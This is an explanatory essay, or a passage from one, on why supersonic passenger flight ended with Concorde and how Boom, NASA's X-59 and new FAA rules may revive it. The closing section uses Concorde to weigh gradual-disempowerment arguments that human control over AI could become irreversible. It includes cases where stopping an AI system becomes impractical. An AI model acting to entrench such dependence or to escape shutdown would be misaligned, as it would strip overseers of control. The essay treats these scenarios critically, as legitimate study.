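fuel fraction = 1 − exp(−R·c / (V·L/D))

R is the distance, V is the speed, L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, treated as a single number, and c is the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust. The exponential function, exp, appears because the aircraft gets lighter as it flies. The thrust it needs at any moment is its current weight divided by L/D, so it burns the same fraction of its remaining weight in every kilometre.

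The distance from Paris to New York is about 5,850 km.

| | Concorde | Modern subsonic airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, R | 5,850 km | 5,850 km |
| Speed, V | 2,150 km/h | 900 km/h |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 7.14 | 19 |
| Fuel consumption, c | 1.2 per hour | 0.55 to 0.6 per hour |
| Fuel fraction | 37% | 17% to 19% |

For Concorde, R·c is 7,020 and V·L/D is about 15,350. Their ratio is 0.457, and 1 − exp(−0.457) is 0.37, so Concorde burned about 37% of its initial weight as fuel. It burned between five and six times as much fuel per hour for each tonne of its weight, but its speed cut the flight time by more than half, so it used only about twice the share of its weight.

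### From fuel to fares

Concorde weighed about 185 tonnes at take-off, or 1.85 tonnes for each of its 100 seats, and 37 per cent of that is about 680 kilograms of fuel. The AAE gives 800 kilograms per passenger between Paris and New York, compared with less than 140 on a modern airliner. The equation covers only the cruise, but Concorde also used afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, to take off and to pass through the speed of sound. They doubled its fuel consumption for less than 20 per cent more thrust.

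A modern airliner that burns 140 kilograms of fuel per passenger, or 18 per cent of its weight, must weigh about 780 kilograms per passenger at take-off. Concorde weighed more than twice as much per passenger and burned twice the share of its weight. Including the afterburners, it used nearly six times as much fuel per passenger. Kamp's comparison with a jumbo jet suggested eight times as much, but it implies that a jumbo designed in the 1960s used only about 100 kilograms a seat, so the AAE's ratio is easier to believe.

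Creedy, who interviewed Eddington in 2018, wrote that the total cost of moving a passenger one kilometre was about eight times as high on Concorde as on a Boeing 777. The AAE puts fuel at only 10 per cent of Concorde's operating costs and maintenance at 50 per cent.

If both sources are right, Concorde would have cost £8 to carry a passenger as far as a 777 could for £1. That £8 would have included 80p for fuel and £4 for maintenance. The 777's fuel would have cost about 14p, so the extra fuel explains only 66p of the £7 difference.

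Most of Concorde's extra expense compared with subsonic aircraft came from its small fleet and low use. Even the busiest Concorde flew only 926 hours in a year, while subsonic long-haul aircraft fly 2,000 to 3,000, according to Acoustics Today (2015). A larger fleet of successors would have avoided only some of this expense. Concorde's engines ran much hotter in the cruise than subsonic engines do, which limited how long they lasted. Together with their casings, air intakes and nozzles, they made up almost 30 per cent of the aircraft's empty weight, compared with 15 to 17 per cent on a subsonic long-haul airliner.

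The same equation shows why Concorde could not have crossed the Pacific. Los Angeles to Tokyo is about 8,800 km, so the fuel needed rises to 50 per cent of take-off weight. Reserves took up another 8 per cent, and the aircraft itself, with its crew and supplies, took 43 per cent. The total is 101 per cent, which leaves nothing for passengers. Gall, a NASA engineer, made the same general point in *Study of an Efficient Long-Range Mach 2.7 Supersonic Transport Configuration Concept* (1985), calling Concorde "too marginal in range, payload, and fuel consumption" to be fully viable.

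### The sonic boom and the 1973 ban

A supersonic aircraft makes shock waves along its whole length. On the way to the ground they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as the boom. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, describes this in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Everyone under the flight path can hear the boom, because the shock waves travel with the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically.

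Engineers measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). According to NASA, Concorde's boom measured 1.94 psf when the aircraft flew at Mach 2 and 52,000 feet. That is less than a thousandth of normal air pressure, but the rise is very sudden. NASA expects some public reaction between 1.5 and 2 psf, and rare minor damage to buildings between 2 and 5. Buildings in good condition have survived 11 psf in tests. Concorde's boom would therefore mostly have been a nuisance, but it would have affected everyone along the route each time an aircraft passed.

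In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special authorisation. It said it aimed to protect people from sonic booms, not to forbid speed itself. But researchers could not agree on what level of boom was acceptable, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms, so the FAA limited speed instead. A 1978 rule also barred aircraft flying to or from American airports from letting a boom reach the coast. The speed limit was still in force in 2026, when the FAA proposed replacing it with a limit on the boom.

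The ban ruled out supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles and on every other route across the country. Other governments also kept sonic booms off their land, which had forced Concorde to take detours on the way to Asia. Chatelain told Thomas that Concorde's planners had meant it to fly supersonically over land.

Concorde could comply with the ban by flying below the speed of sound over land, but flights to inland cities such as Chicago or Frankfurt would then have been slower and had less range. Its lift-to-drag ratio was better at Mach 0.93 than at Mach 2, but it covered much less ground each hour, and the AAE's figures imply that it flew more than a fifth less far on each tonne of fuel.

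The restrictions also slowed the research that might have led to a better rule. According to the U.S. Department of Defense (2024), the major research programmes on the effects of sonic booms ended after the United States cancelled its own supersonic airliner and governments confined Concorde to ocean routes. Regulators were left with little new evidence about how loud a boom people would tolerate.

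### Noise at the airport

A successor would also have had to be quiet enough for people living near airports, even if it never flew supersonically over land. Supersonic engines rely on a fast exhaust, and the sound power of a jet rises with roughly the eighth power of its exhaust speed. Doubling that speed makes the sound about 250 times as powerful. Regulators add up an aircraft's noise levels at three measuring points, and Concorde's total was about 90 decibels above that of the newest twin-engined aircraft with the same range.

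The FAA had exempted the existing Concordes from its take-off and landing noise limits, but it did not intend to exempt a new design. In 1994 it said that a future supersonic airliner must have no greater noise impact on a community than a subsonic one, and in 2008 it said that the same noise limits would apply to both.

The manufacturers could not meet both the noise limits and their performance targets. Around 1980, Aérospatiale and the engine maker SNECMA compared four engines for a new airliner. Those with little or no fan airflow gave the lightest aircraft and the lowest fuel consumption, but they exceeded the noise limits of the time. Engineers then proposed an engine that would work like a quiet fan engine at take-off and like a narrow jet in the cruise. The AAE reports that at best this would have removed 40 to 50 of Concorde's 90 extra decibels, leaving it about 20 above the present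 limit. SNECMA expected the engine to take 15 years to develop.

### Who would have paid for a new aircraft?

Manufacturers have to recover the cost of designing, testing and certifying an aircraft from its sales. In April 2000 European manufacturers estimated that developing a new long-range supersonic airliner would cost $17.4 billion for the airframe alone, in 1997 prices. Engines and a few later versions would have raised the total to $25–30 billion. Developing a conventional airliner could cost "upwards of $10 billion" at about that time, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing to scrap Sonic Cruiser in shift from faster to cheaper* (2002).

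| Aircraft | Development cost | Number sold | Development cost per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supersonic airliner | $25–30 billion | 400 | $63–75 million |
| The same, with poor sales | $25–30 billion | 100 | $250–300 million |
| New conventional airliner | $10 billion | 1,500 | $7 million |

In 2002, forecasters expected demand for up to 3,000 mid-sized airliners, and the 1,500 is half of that. The manufacturers' own estimate was worse than the first row, at $350 million per supersonic aircraft. That included $150 million for development, about twice the result of dividing the development cost by the number of aircraft. The manufacturers may have included interest on money spent years before the first sale, but the AAE does not explain the difference.

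The assumption of 400 sales was also optimistic. According to Owen, ministers heard in 1962 that manufacturers could sell at least 150 to 170 Concordes, but only fourteen entered airline service. A faster aircraft can make more trips, so airlines need fewer of them to carry the same passengers, and the manufacturer has fewer sales from which to recover its costs.

Some engineers were more optimistic. At the 2003 Paris air show, a researcher named Herrmann presented a wing for a Mach 1.6 airliner that he said would cost only 20 to 25 per cent more to operate than a subsonic one, according to FlightGlobal. Even that increase might have been too much. EUROSUP, a European research project, concluded that manufacturers could launch a supersonic airliner, but that fares would have to be close to subsonic ones, based on market surveys, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

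### Alliance, the Sonic Cruiser and Aerion

Soon after Concorde entered service in 1976, its builders proposed a Concorde B, which would have flown about 500 nautical miles further and been about 10 decibels quieter at take-off, but they never built it. Aérospatiale kept a small team together to design a successor, and British and later German manufacturers joined the work, which became known as Alliance.

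The Alliance designers planned for 200 to 250 seats. They expected a wider wing and a relatively slimmer body to give a lift-to-drag ratio of about 10. If we put a ratio of 10.2 into the Breguet equation and keep Concorde's other values, the fuel fraction for Paris to New York falls from 37 per cent to 27. That would have been a large improvement, but subsonic airliners were still much more efficient, and Alliance would also have needed the quiet engine that nobody had developed. Work on Alliance stalled in the early 2000s.

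American manufacturers studied a rival with 250 to 300 seats that could cross the Pacific, and NASA set up a research programme with industry to remove the obstacles to building it, according to the National Research Council's *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992). Noise was a serious problem for this aircraft too. By 1999 the manufacturers had postponed development by ten years, according to a caption in *Aerospatiale, BAe, DaimlerChrysler Alliance* on Aviadejavu, an online archive, and the airliner was never built.

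Boeing's Sonic Cruiser, announced in 2001, was a more modest idea. It would have carried 225 passengers at just below the speed of sound, according to AVweb's *Boeing's Sonic Cruiser Is Grounded*. That was too slow to be an equivalent replacement for Concorde, but it would have saved about three hours on a flight across the Pacific. Boeing also offered airlines a design that used the same technology to cut operating costs by 15 to 20 per cent at normal speed. Airlines preferred the second design, according to Flight International, and Boeing shelved the Sonic Cruiser in December 2002. The second design became the 787.

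This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether airlines would rather buy speed or savings, but it came little more than a year after the attacks of September 2001, and that timing favoured savings. Alan Mulally, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told CNN Money (2002) that "their cost structure just leads them to something that will improve operating efficiency". Airlines were also choosing for their passengers, some of whom might have paid to save time.

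Aerion, an American company backed by the financier Robert Bass, started work in 2003 on a supersonic business jet for 8 to 12 people. Business jets looked promising because their wealthy buyers care less about the cost per seat. The final design, the AS2, would have flown at up to Mach 1.4 over the sea and cost $120 million.

Aerion closed on 21 May 2021, according to AIN's *Elusive Funding Unravels Expansive Ambitions at Aerion* (2021). It needed more than $5 billion to bring the aircraft to market, and Bass had set a limit on what he would spend. Boeing, which had reportedly invested several hundred million dollars for a 40 per cent stake, was struggling with the grounding of its 737 Max and the pandemic. Aerion claimed orders worth $11.2 billion, or about 93 aircraft at the advertised price, but it is unclear how many customers had paid significant deposits. The two customers that AIN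 names accounted for 40 aircraft, 20 of them only options. Analysts expected the whole market to be 300 supersonic business jets over ten years, and Aerion planned to build that many itself.

The AAE doubted that Aerion's aircraft would perform as promised. Between 2007 and 2017, its planned weight had grown from 40.8 to 60.3 tonnes and its number of engines from two to three. Aerion advertised a range of 4,200 nautical miles, but the AAE estimated 2,680 to 3,300, too little to guarantee an Atlantic crossing. The AAE's study drew on the experience of people who had worked on Concorde and might underrate a newcomer, and Aerion later changed its design. But a European project with 37 partners had already studied eight-seat supersonic jets between 2005 and 2009, and dropped the idea because it could not make such a jet both profitable and environmentally acceptable.

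Flying at Mach 1.4 would not have avoided the fuel problem either. Starr estimates that Concorde got 14 passenger-miles per gallon at Mach 1.2 and 23 at its cruising speed, because a faster flight burns fuel for less time and wave drag levels off as speed rises. An aircraft designed for lower speeds would be more efficient than Concorde at those speeds, but the AAE found that the European project's designs for Mach 1.6 and 1.8 were about as fuel-efficient as Concorde at Mach 2.

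### Physics, regulation or lack of demand?

The American ban on supersonic flight over land only partly explains the gap, because supersonic flight over the ocean was always legal. Concorde flew between Europe and New York for almost 26 years while the ban was in force, and any manufacturer could have built a new aircraft for the same route. The ban made the market smaller, which mattered because the development cost was so high. It also made investors wait. When Aerion began, regulators told it to show there was enough interest before they would consider new noise rules, but a company can hardly find customers for illegal routes.

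Lack of demand is harder to judge. Chatelain told Thomas that the market "was never there" and that his flights carried 30 to 40 passengers, but he flew Concorde only in its last two years, when demand was weakest. The aircraft had been much fuller in the 1980s. 3AF, the French aerospace society, says that Concorde opened "a flight domain, but not a market", which seems closer to the truth. There were enough customers for a dozen aircraft that taxpayers had already paid for, but there is no evidence that there were enough for the hundreds a manufacturer would need to sell.

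Concorde had shown that a supersonic airliner was possible, but physics limited the range, made the engines noisy, and raised the cost of building and running each aircraft, all of which reduced the number that airlines would buy. If supersonic airliners had been as quiet and economical as ordinary ones, airlines would surely have bought them for the Atlantic and the Pacific despite the ban. If the United States had lifted the ban in 2003 and nothing else had changed, a new Concorde would still have used several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary airliner and failed the airport noise limits. Physics therefore looks like the larger obstacle, though the ban made a difficult business worse.

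The other difference from 1962 was who would bear the loss. The two governments had to pay for Concorde at the start because neither the manufacturers nor the British state airline put in their own money. Later projects had to persuade manufacturers and private investors, who expected a return and could earn more from efficient subsonic aircraft.

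## How close are the attempts to bring supersonic passenger flight back?

At the end of 2026 no airline was selling supersonic flights, and the most advanced project to restart them was unlikely to carry passengers before 2030 or 2031. On 3 December the manufacturer Bombardier celebrated a Guinness record for the fastest civilian aircraft since Concorde, according to KMUW's *Bombardier aircraft certified as world's fastest civilian plane* (2026). The aircraft, a business jet called the Global 8000, has a top speed of Mach 0.95, which is below the speed of sound.

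### Boom's airliner

The most advanced project belongs to Boom Supersonic, an American company. Blake Scholl founded it after seeing a retired Concorde in a Seattle museum, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). In January 2025 Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier. On 10 February it did so again without a sonic boom reaching the ground, using a technique called Mach cutoff.

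The XB-1 flew on second-hand military engines. Its flights showed that a private company could design a supersonic aircraft and fly it safely, but they did not test whether Boom could build an engine that is quiet, economical and durable enough for an airline.

Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. The company says fares would be comparable to today's business class, whereas a Concorde ticket cost more than first class. No airline has set a fare yet, and the extra fuel that supersonic flight needs will make it hard to keep fares that low.

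United Airlines, American Airlines and Japan Airlines have placed 130 orders and pre-orders between them. The orders and pre-orders are conditional, so the airlines can still withdraw if the aircraft disappoints them. Most of the airlines that reserved Concordes in the 1960s withdrew.

### Boom's engine and the data centres

Rolls-Royce, which had helped build Concorde's engines, became Boom's engine partner in 2020 and left the project in 2022. GE and Safran, two other large engine makers, said they were not interested, and Pratt & Whitney said supersonic engines were not part of its plans. Boom then decided to develop its own engine, Symphony.

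In the core of a jet engine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, fuel burns in that air, and the hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor. Symphony's core would also drive a large fan at the front, and the engine would produce about 40,000 pounds of thrust.

Boom ran a prototype engine core for the first time on 21 November 2026, near Denver. It started on the second attempt and reached 6,500 revolutions per minute while nearly 2,000 sensors recorded data. Scholl said the company had put the chance of success below 50 per cent. Engineers deliberately kept the run short and planned to push the core harder over the following two months. Ryan (2026), in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, describes the run as the start of ground testing. Boom expects to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027. It must then certify the engine and build, fly and certify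 the airliner.

The same core will first go into Superpower, a 42-megawatt gas turbine that generates electricity for data centres. Boom says the two engines share more than 75 per cent of their parts. AI data centres need more power than they can easily buy, and Boom hopes that selling them turbines will help pay for Overture.

In December 2025 Boom announced that Crusoe, a data-centre company, had ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion, or about $43 million each. The deal collapsed in September 2026, and Crusoe said it would keep using turbines, "just not Boom's". Scholl says other customers, whom he has not named, will receive about 250 megawatts of turbines in 2027, which would be six machines worth perhaps $260 million at the price Crusoe agreed to.

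Even a successful turbine business would take years to pay for an airliner. Boom plans to build 50 turbines a year by 2029. At Crusoe's price, they would bring in about $2.2 billion a year. If Boom kept a fifth of that as profit, it would have about $430 million a year for Overture. Aerion, the business-jet company that closed in 2021, needed more than $5 billion for an aircraft with 8 to 12 seats. Boom would need almost twelve years of those profits to raise that much, and Overture is a much bigger aircraft. Investors might lend against the turbine income, but they would first want to see the turbines working.

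Boom's official target for Overture was 2029. In an interview released on 28 October 2026, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "It's not going to happen in '29. It's going to take longer" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). He did not say which milestone he meant. His view is useful evidence because United is one of Boom's main customers and has little reason to disparage the project. Days later Scholl admitted that Overture "might be a year or two later than we hoped". He said this before Boom had run even the core of its engine, so further delays are likely.

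### How Mach cutoff works

Mach cutoff uses the temperature of the air to keep a sonic boom from reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air. On an average day its speed is about 340 metres per second near the ground, where the air is 15°C, and about 295 metres per second at cruising height, where the air is around −57°C.

Suppose an aircraft is flying at Mach 1.1, or about 325 metres per second, in still air:

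1. Its shock wave slants down and forwards towards the ground.
2. The lower part of the wave enters warmer air, where it moves faster than the part above it.
3. The wave therefore swings round towards the horizontal, much as a car turns when the wheels on one side are moving faster than those on the other.
4. At the height where sound travels at 325 metres per second, the same speed as the aircraft, the wave stops descending and bends back upwards.

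That height is well above the ground, so the boom never reaches the surface. A weak disturbance called an evanescent wave still does, and NASA measured it as a low rumble at about the level of background street noise, according to the FAA.

If the aircraft flies faster than sound travels at ground level, the wave reaches the ground before it can turn. In still air the limit is therefore 340 divided by 295, or about Mach 1.15. Wind changes the figure because the limit applies to speed over the ground. Against a headwind of 40 metres per second, the aircraft could reach an airspeed of 380 metres per second, which is Mach 1.29. With a tailwind of the same speed, the limit would be Mach 1.02. In practice the limit is usually between about Mach 1.1 and 1.3.

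A headwind raises the permitted Mach number, but it doesn't get passengers there any sooner, because the plane's speed over the ground can't be much more than 1,225 kilometres per hour. New York to Los Angeles is roughly 4,000 kilometres, so the cruise would take about three and a quarter hours, compared with nearly four and a half at an ordinary airliner's 900 kilometres per hour. Passengers would save a little over an hour, whereas Concorde saved them three and a half hours across the Atlantic. Low supersonic speeds also waste fuel, since Concorde got far fewer miles per gallon at Mach 1.2 than at Mach 2.

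Airlines would have to use Mach cutoff along a whole route, through changing weather and over high ground, where cooler air lowers the speed limit. The FAA expects them to need reliable weather data, a validated computer model that predicts where the shock waves will go, and a way to keep pilots below the limit. The XB-1 and an earlier NASA project showed that Mach cutoff works on test flights, but nobody has shown that it works in daily scheduled service.

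### What NASA's X-59 does differently

NASA is testing a way to make the boom quieter so that faster aircraft could fly over land. Its X-59, built by Lockheed Martin, has a very long nose and other features that keep its shock waves from merging into the two strong ones that people hear as a boom. People on the ground should hear a soft thump instead. Because the X-59 relies on its shape to reduce the boom, it can cruise at Mach 1.4, above the limit for Mach cutoff.

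The X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025 and made its first supersonic flight on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). A week later it reached its design conditions of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026). By its first anniversary it had made 40 more flights and reached Mach 1.53 and more than 56,000 feet, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). NASA announced on 23 November that it had formally taken ownership of the aircraft from Lockheed Martin, according to GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026).

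The X-59's handling on these flights closely matched NASA's computer simulations, but the flights have not yet shown that the aircraft is quiet. A chase plane accompanied the X-59 on each of its first 25 flights, and the chase plane's sonic booms drowned out any sound from the X-59, according to dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight*. NASA was preparing to measure the X-59's sound in the next phase of testing. After that, NASA will fly it over selected communities, ask residents what they heard and how much it bothered them, and give the results to American and international regulators.

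The X-59 is a research aircraft and will never carry passengers. Even if the tests go well, a manufacturer would still have to apply the same shaping to an airliner, which would be heavier and so would tend to make a stronger boom.

### The proposed American rule

On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the 1973 speed limit over land with a limit on the boom. An aircraft could fly faster than sound over the United States if its boom caused an overpressure of no more than 0.11 psf on the ground. Concorde's boom, at 1.94 psf, was nearly eighteen times as strong. An operator would have to show the FAA by measurement or modelling that it could stay within the limit, but would then not need permission for each flight or area. Operators currently need a special authorisation, which covers only testing in isolated areas. The FAA has issued four, including one for the XB-1.

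The FAA lacked data on how strong a boom people would tolerate, so it chose 0.11 psf, the level at which measurements showed that Mach cutoff had worked and only faint remnants of the boom were left. Some of those measurements came from Concorde. In a study published in 1980, American researchers had recorded weak secondary booms that reached New England from Concordes out at sea by bouncing off the upper atmosphere.

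The 0.11 psf limit favours aircraft that use Mach cutoff, and therefore Boom, whose XB-1 had already demonstrated the technique. It does less for manufacturers who want to build aircraft shaped to soften the sonic boom, like the X-59. The FAA said that such aircraft need more research and that it would not allow them to exceed the limit in the meantime, though one could still qualify if its thump was weak enough.

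The FAA left airport noise, which had stopped earlier designs, for a separate rule. In June it planned to propose limits for take-off and landing before the end of the year and to finish both rules by mid-2027, according to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). No second proposal seems to have appeared by early December. Until one does, Boom can't be sure how quiet Overture's engines must be, and the FAA does not expect a manufacturer to apply for a type certificate based on the first rule alone.

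The rule would also apply only in the United States. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, does not expect to finish its own standard for quiet booms until 2031, and other governments can keep their bans.

The FAA was acting on an executive order that President Trump signed on 6 June 2025. It told the agency to repeal the ban, set noise standards within two years and work with foreign regulators. A bill in Congress, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, has a similar aim and had passed the House of Representatives by early June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). If it became law, the change would be harder for a later president to reverse.

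### What it takes to recover a lost capability

Concorde carried passengers for 27 years and nine months, and by the end of 2026 it had been out of service for just over 23 years. In July 2031 it will have been out of service for as long as it was in service. Overture will enter service at about that time if it is two years late.

Developing a supersonic airliner again may take as long as it did the first time. Concorde took a little over thirteen years from the 1962 treaty to its first paying passengers. Sergei Korotkov, the chief designer of Russia's United Aircraft Corporation, says a new Russian supersonic airliner would take 10 to 15 years from the signing of a contract, according to ПРАЙМ's *В ОАК рассказали о сроках создания нового сверхзвукового пассажирского самолета* (2026). Russia inherited the work on the Tu-144, the Soviet supersonic airliner, and Korotkov says it was not wasted.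 But its designers never solved the problems of sonic boom and exhaust emissions, and work on a new aircraft is now practically paused.

Supersonic flight itself was never lost, because air forces went on using it, and Boom could buy engines for its test aircraft second-hand. What the airline industry lacked by the 2020s was the means to do it commercially:

- **An engine.** Military engines are too noisy and use too much fuel for an airline, and the established manufacturers declined to develop a civil one.
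- **Suppliers.** Boom is setting up its own production of turbine blades, the parts that have to withstand the most heat. "When we bet on suppliers, we tend to be disappointed," Scholl said.
- **Certification experience.** The FAA has no current noise standard for a new supersonic airliner. It could not estimate what meeting the boom limit would cost, because nobody had done it.

Concorde's retirement caused only some of this. Its engines would have failed modern noise limits, so a successor would have needed new ones even if Concorde were still flying. But an industry still flying a supersonic fleet would have had working suppliers, and engineers and regulators who dealt with the aircraft every week. Boom has had to find or train such people while designing its own aircraft.

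Overture would be slower and smaller than Concorde, so it is debatable whether it would count as recovering the lost capability. The table compares cruise times in still air between Paris and New York, a distance of about 5,850 kilometres.

| Aircraft | Cruise time | Time saved | Share of Concorde's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airliner, 900 km/h | 6 h 30 min | – | – |
| Global 8000 at Mach 0.95 | 5 h 48 min | 42 min | 19% |
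| An airliner at the X-59's Mach 1.4 | 3 h 56 min | 2 h 34 min | 68% |
| Overture at Mach 1.7 | 3 h 15 min | 3 h 15 min | 86% |
| Concorde at Mach 2 | 2 h 43 min | 3 h 47 min | 100% |

Overture would restore the capability, since it would carry paying passengers faster than sound. It would not quite match Concorde, but few travellers would notice an extra half hour. An executive could again leave Paris mid-morning and reach New York before the working day began. At Mach 0.95, the executive would have to leave about two and a half hours earlier to arrive at the same time.

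The number of aircraft probably matters more than their speed. If the airlines took all 130 Overtures, they would have about 8,000 to 10,000 supersonic seats, compared with 1,400 in the Concorde fleet. They could also share the cost of engineers, spares and support. If they took only a dozen, Overture would face the same small-fleet costs that helped end Concorde's service.

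## Does Concorde show that societies would accept worse performance after withdrawing AI?

Some researchers argue that once people hand enough work and decisions to AI systems, they will not be able to take them back. Concorde looks like evidence against this, because Britain and France gave up an advanced technology that worked, and travellers have accepted slower flights since. How strong this evidence is depends on what the researchers think people cannot undo, and on how closely losing AI would resemble losing Concorde.

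### Why handing work to AI might be irreversible

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people, whose votes and purchases would also count for less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

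This can happen without anyone planning it. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that don't, and countries that limit AI fall behind those that don't. Companies that grow rich from AI can also lobby for rules that let them use more of it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could end in "an effectively irreversible loss of human influence", though they believe people can still prevent it.

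On this view, people could still switch the AI systems off in principle, but they might lack the power to insist on it or be unable to manage without them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about a single organisation, which can have the legal right to stop an AI system but find it impractical because it has no workable alternative.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls the point of no return the reversibility threshold. Institutions can rebuild lost human expertise in the normal way before this threshold, but beyond it rebuilding would cost so much more than continuing to use AI that no institution would rationally do it.

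In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach the threshold after about 18 years. That figure is weak evidence, because Sahoo took the rates of decline from studies of other kinds of organisation. The main equation also has no term for training or hiring, so human capacity can only fall or stay level, yet Sahoo reports that it recovers under the most ambitious reforms. Sahoo leaves open where the threshold lies for real institutions.

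### The argument from Concorde

Poole (2019) seems to have come closest to using Concorde against this claim, in *Wake up, humanity! A hi-tech dystopian future is not inevitable*. People once expected all aviation to become supersonic, he wrote, but "sometimes, the future is cancelled". He thought the same could happen to driverless vehicles and "godlike artificial intelligence", because a society can always choose where it goes next. His argument is about technologies that people expect, whereas withdrawing AI would mean giving up something they already use.

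Other writers have argued from different cases that people can restrain a technology. A column in The Guardian cites biologists who, in the 1970s, banned and then regulated experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses American nuclear power. Nobody seems to have published the full argument from Concorde to withdrawing AI, so the version below is a reconstruction:

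1. Carrying passengers faster than sound was an advanced capability that worked and that people valued.
2. Britain and France gave it up in 2003 without an equivalent replacement.
3. Passengers and the public tolerated the loss, and by late 2026 they had done so for 23 years.
4. AI is also an advanced capability, and withdrawing it would leave people with slower or worse results, as withdrawing Concorde did.
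5. Therefore societies could withdraw AI and accept worse performance, so handing work to AI need not be irreversible.

Concorde's history supports the first three statements, but the argument depends on the fourth, that AI is similar enough to Concorde for the same thing to happen.

The conclusion could also mean either that societies sometimes give up an advanced capability, which is a weak claim, or that they would accept losing AI, which is a stronger one. In the stronger claim, "accept" would have to mean that citizens tolerate the loss or that a public body consents to it, because many users would still prefer to have AI.

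One case is enough for the weak reading, because a single counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens. Concorde disproves the view, quoted in the Guardian column, that "the ratchet of progress only ever turns in one direction". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and Concorde shows that progress in one field can stop for decades. But the argument by Kulveit and colleagues can hold even if progress stops in some fields, as long as AI remains attractive to the companies and governments that use it.

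Concorde's retirement alone cannot show that societies would accept worse performance after withdrawing AI. People cite Concorde because it was retired, and they leave out technologies that were kept, such as the jet engine. To judge how likely a society is to give up AI, we would need to count all the useful technologies that societies had a reason to abandon, including the ones they kept.

The essay *As Concorde goes, so do we* considers stagecoaches, paddlewheels and ocean liners, finds no other case in which people settled for something less, and suggests that Concorde's retirement "may be unique". If so, the retirement is a poor guide to what people would do about AI.

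### How alike are Concorde and AI?

A single case can still be informative if it closely resembles the one we care about. The table compares Concorde in 2003 with AI on six points.

| | Concorde | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | About 93,000 passengers a year | A reported 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT alone |
| Effect on the task | The journey took longer | Some tasks would take longer and others would stop |
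| Older method | In daily use on the same routes | Still in use for most work, but could decline |
| Who had to agree | Two airlines and Airbus | Many companies and governments |
| Effect on rivals | Nobody else offered supersonic flights | Rivals that kept AI would gain |
| Reason for withdrawal | It had stopped paying | Danger, while it still paid |

Concorde's 93,000 passengers a year come to about 1,800 a week, so ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has roughly 670,000 times as many users. The comparison is rough, because the Concorde figure counts journeys and many people use ChatGPT only for trivial things. But the gap is large enough to change who bears the loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Demise of the Concorde Could Not Have Come Fast Enough*, an opinion piece from 2003, welcomed the retirement as a victory for "all that is good and slow" and said that Concorde had changed travel for "a few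 very rich" people. A loss is easier to welcome when it falls on other people. If a government withdrew AI, most of the people it asked to accept the loss would be affected themselves, and they could vote against it.

After Concorde was withdrawn, people could still cross the Atlantic on slower aircraft. Withdrawing AI would have a similar effect on some tasks. A lawyer who drafts letters with a chatbot, for example, could still write them without one, but more slowly. Other tasks would stop altogether. A bank that uses AI to check millions of payments as they happen could not hire enough people to do the same job at the same speed, so it would have to drop the checks or delay the payments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists finance, communications, logistics and medicine among the areas where switching off AI could cause substantial disruption.

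Concorde's passengers could switch easily because nearly everyone else was already flying subsonic aircraft. The airlines had the planes, crews and airport slots, and nobody had to relearn anything. Most of the work AI does in 2026 has a similar fallback, because plenty of people still know how to write, translate and program.

That fallback may not last. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, so the older method could decline even before AI takes over. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models this kind of dependence, predicts that after the loss of AI, skills would not recover in the same way they had declined. Concorde also shows how quickly an unused capability can disappear, since the airlines and Airbus gave up nearly all the aircraft, crews and technical support within eight months. If AI took over most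 work, human skills would be the unused capability. AI now resembles Concorde fairly well in having a fallback, but the resemblance will weaken as people come to depend on AI.

Retiring Concorde took very few decisions, and Airbus's refusal to support the aircraft would have been enough on its own. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, observe that older dangerous technologies, such as nuclear energy, needed physical plants and specialised staff and had to pass through regulatory chokepoints. But people can copy an improved AI model almost instantly and use it anywhere.

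The difference is smaller for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off for everyone, which is more power than Airbus had. But nobody has that power over a model that people have downloaded. Training new large models takes a lot of money and computing power, so governments would probably find it easier to stop companies from doing that than to withdraw the copies already in use.

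Concorde's operators also did not have to worry that a rival would take over the service, because no other airline had a supersonic aircraft. Air France's exit raised British Airways' costs, which encouraged British Airways to withdraw too.

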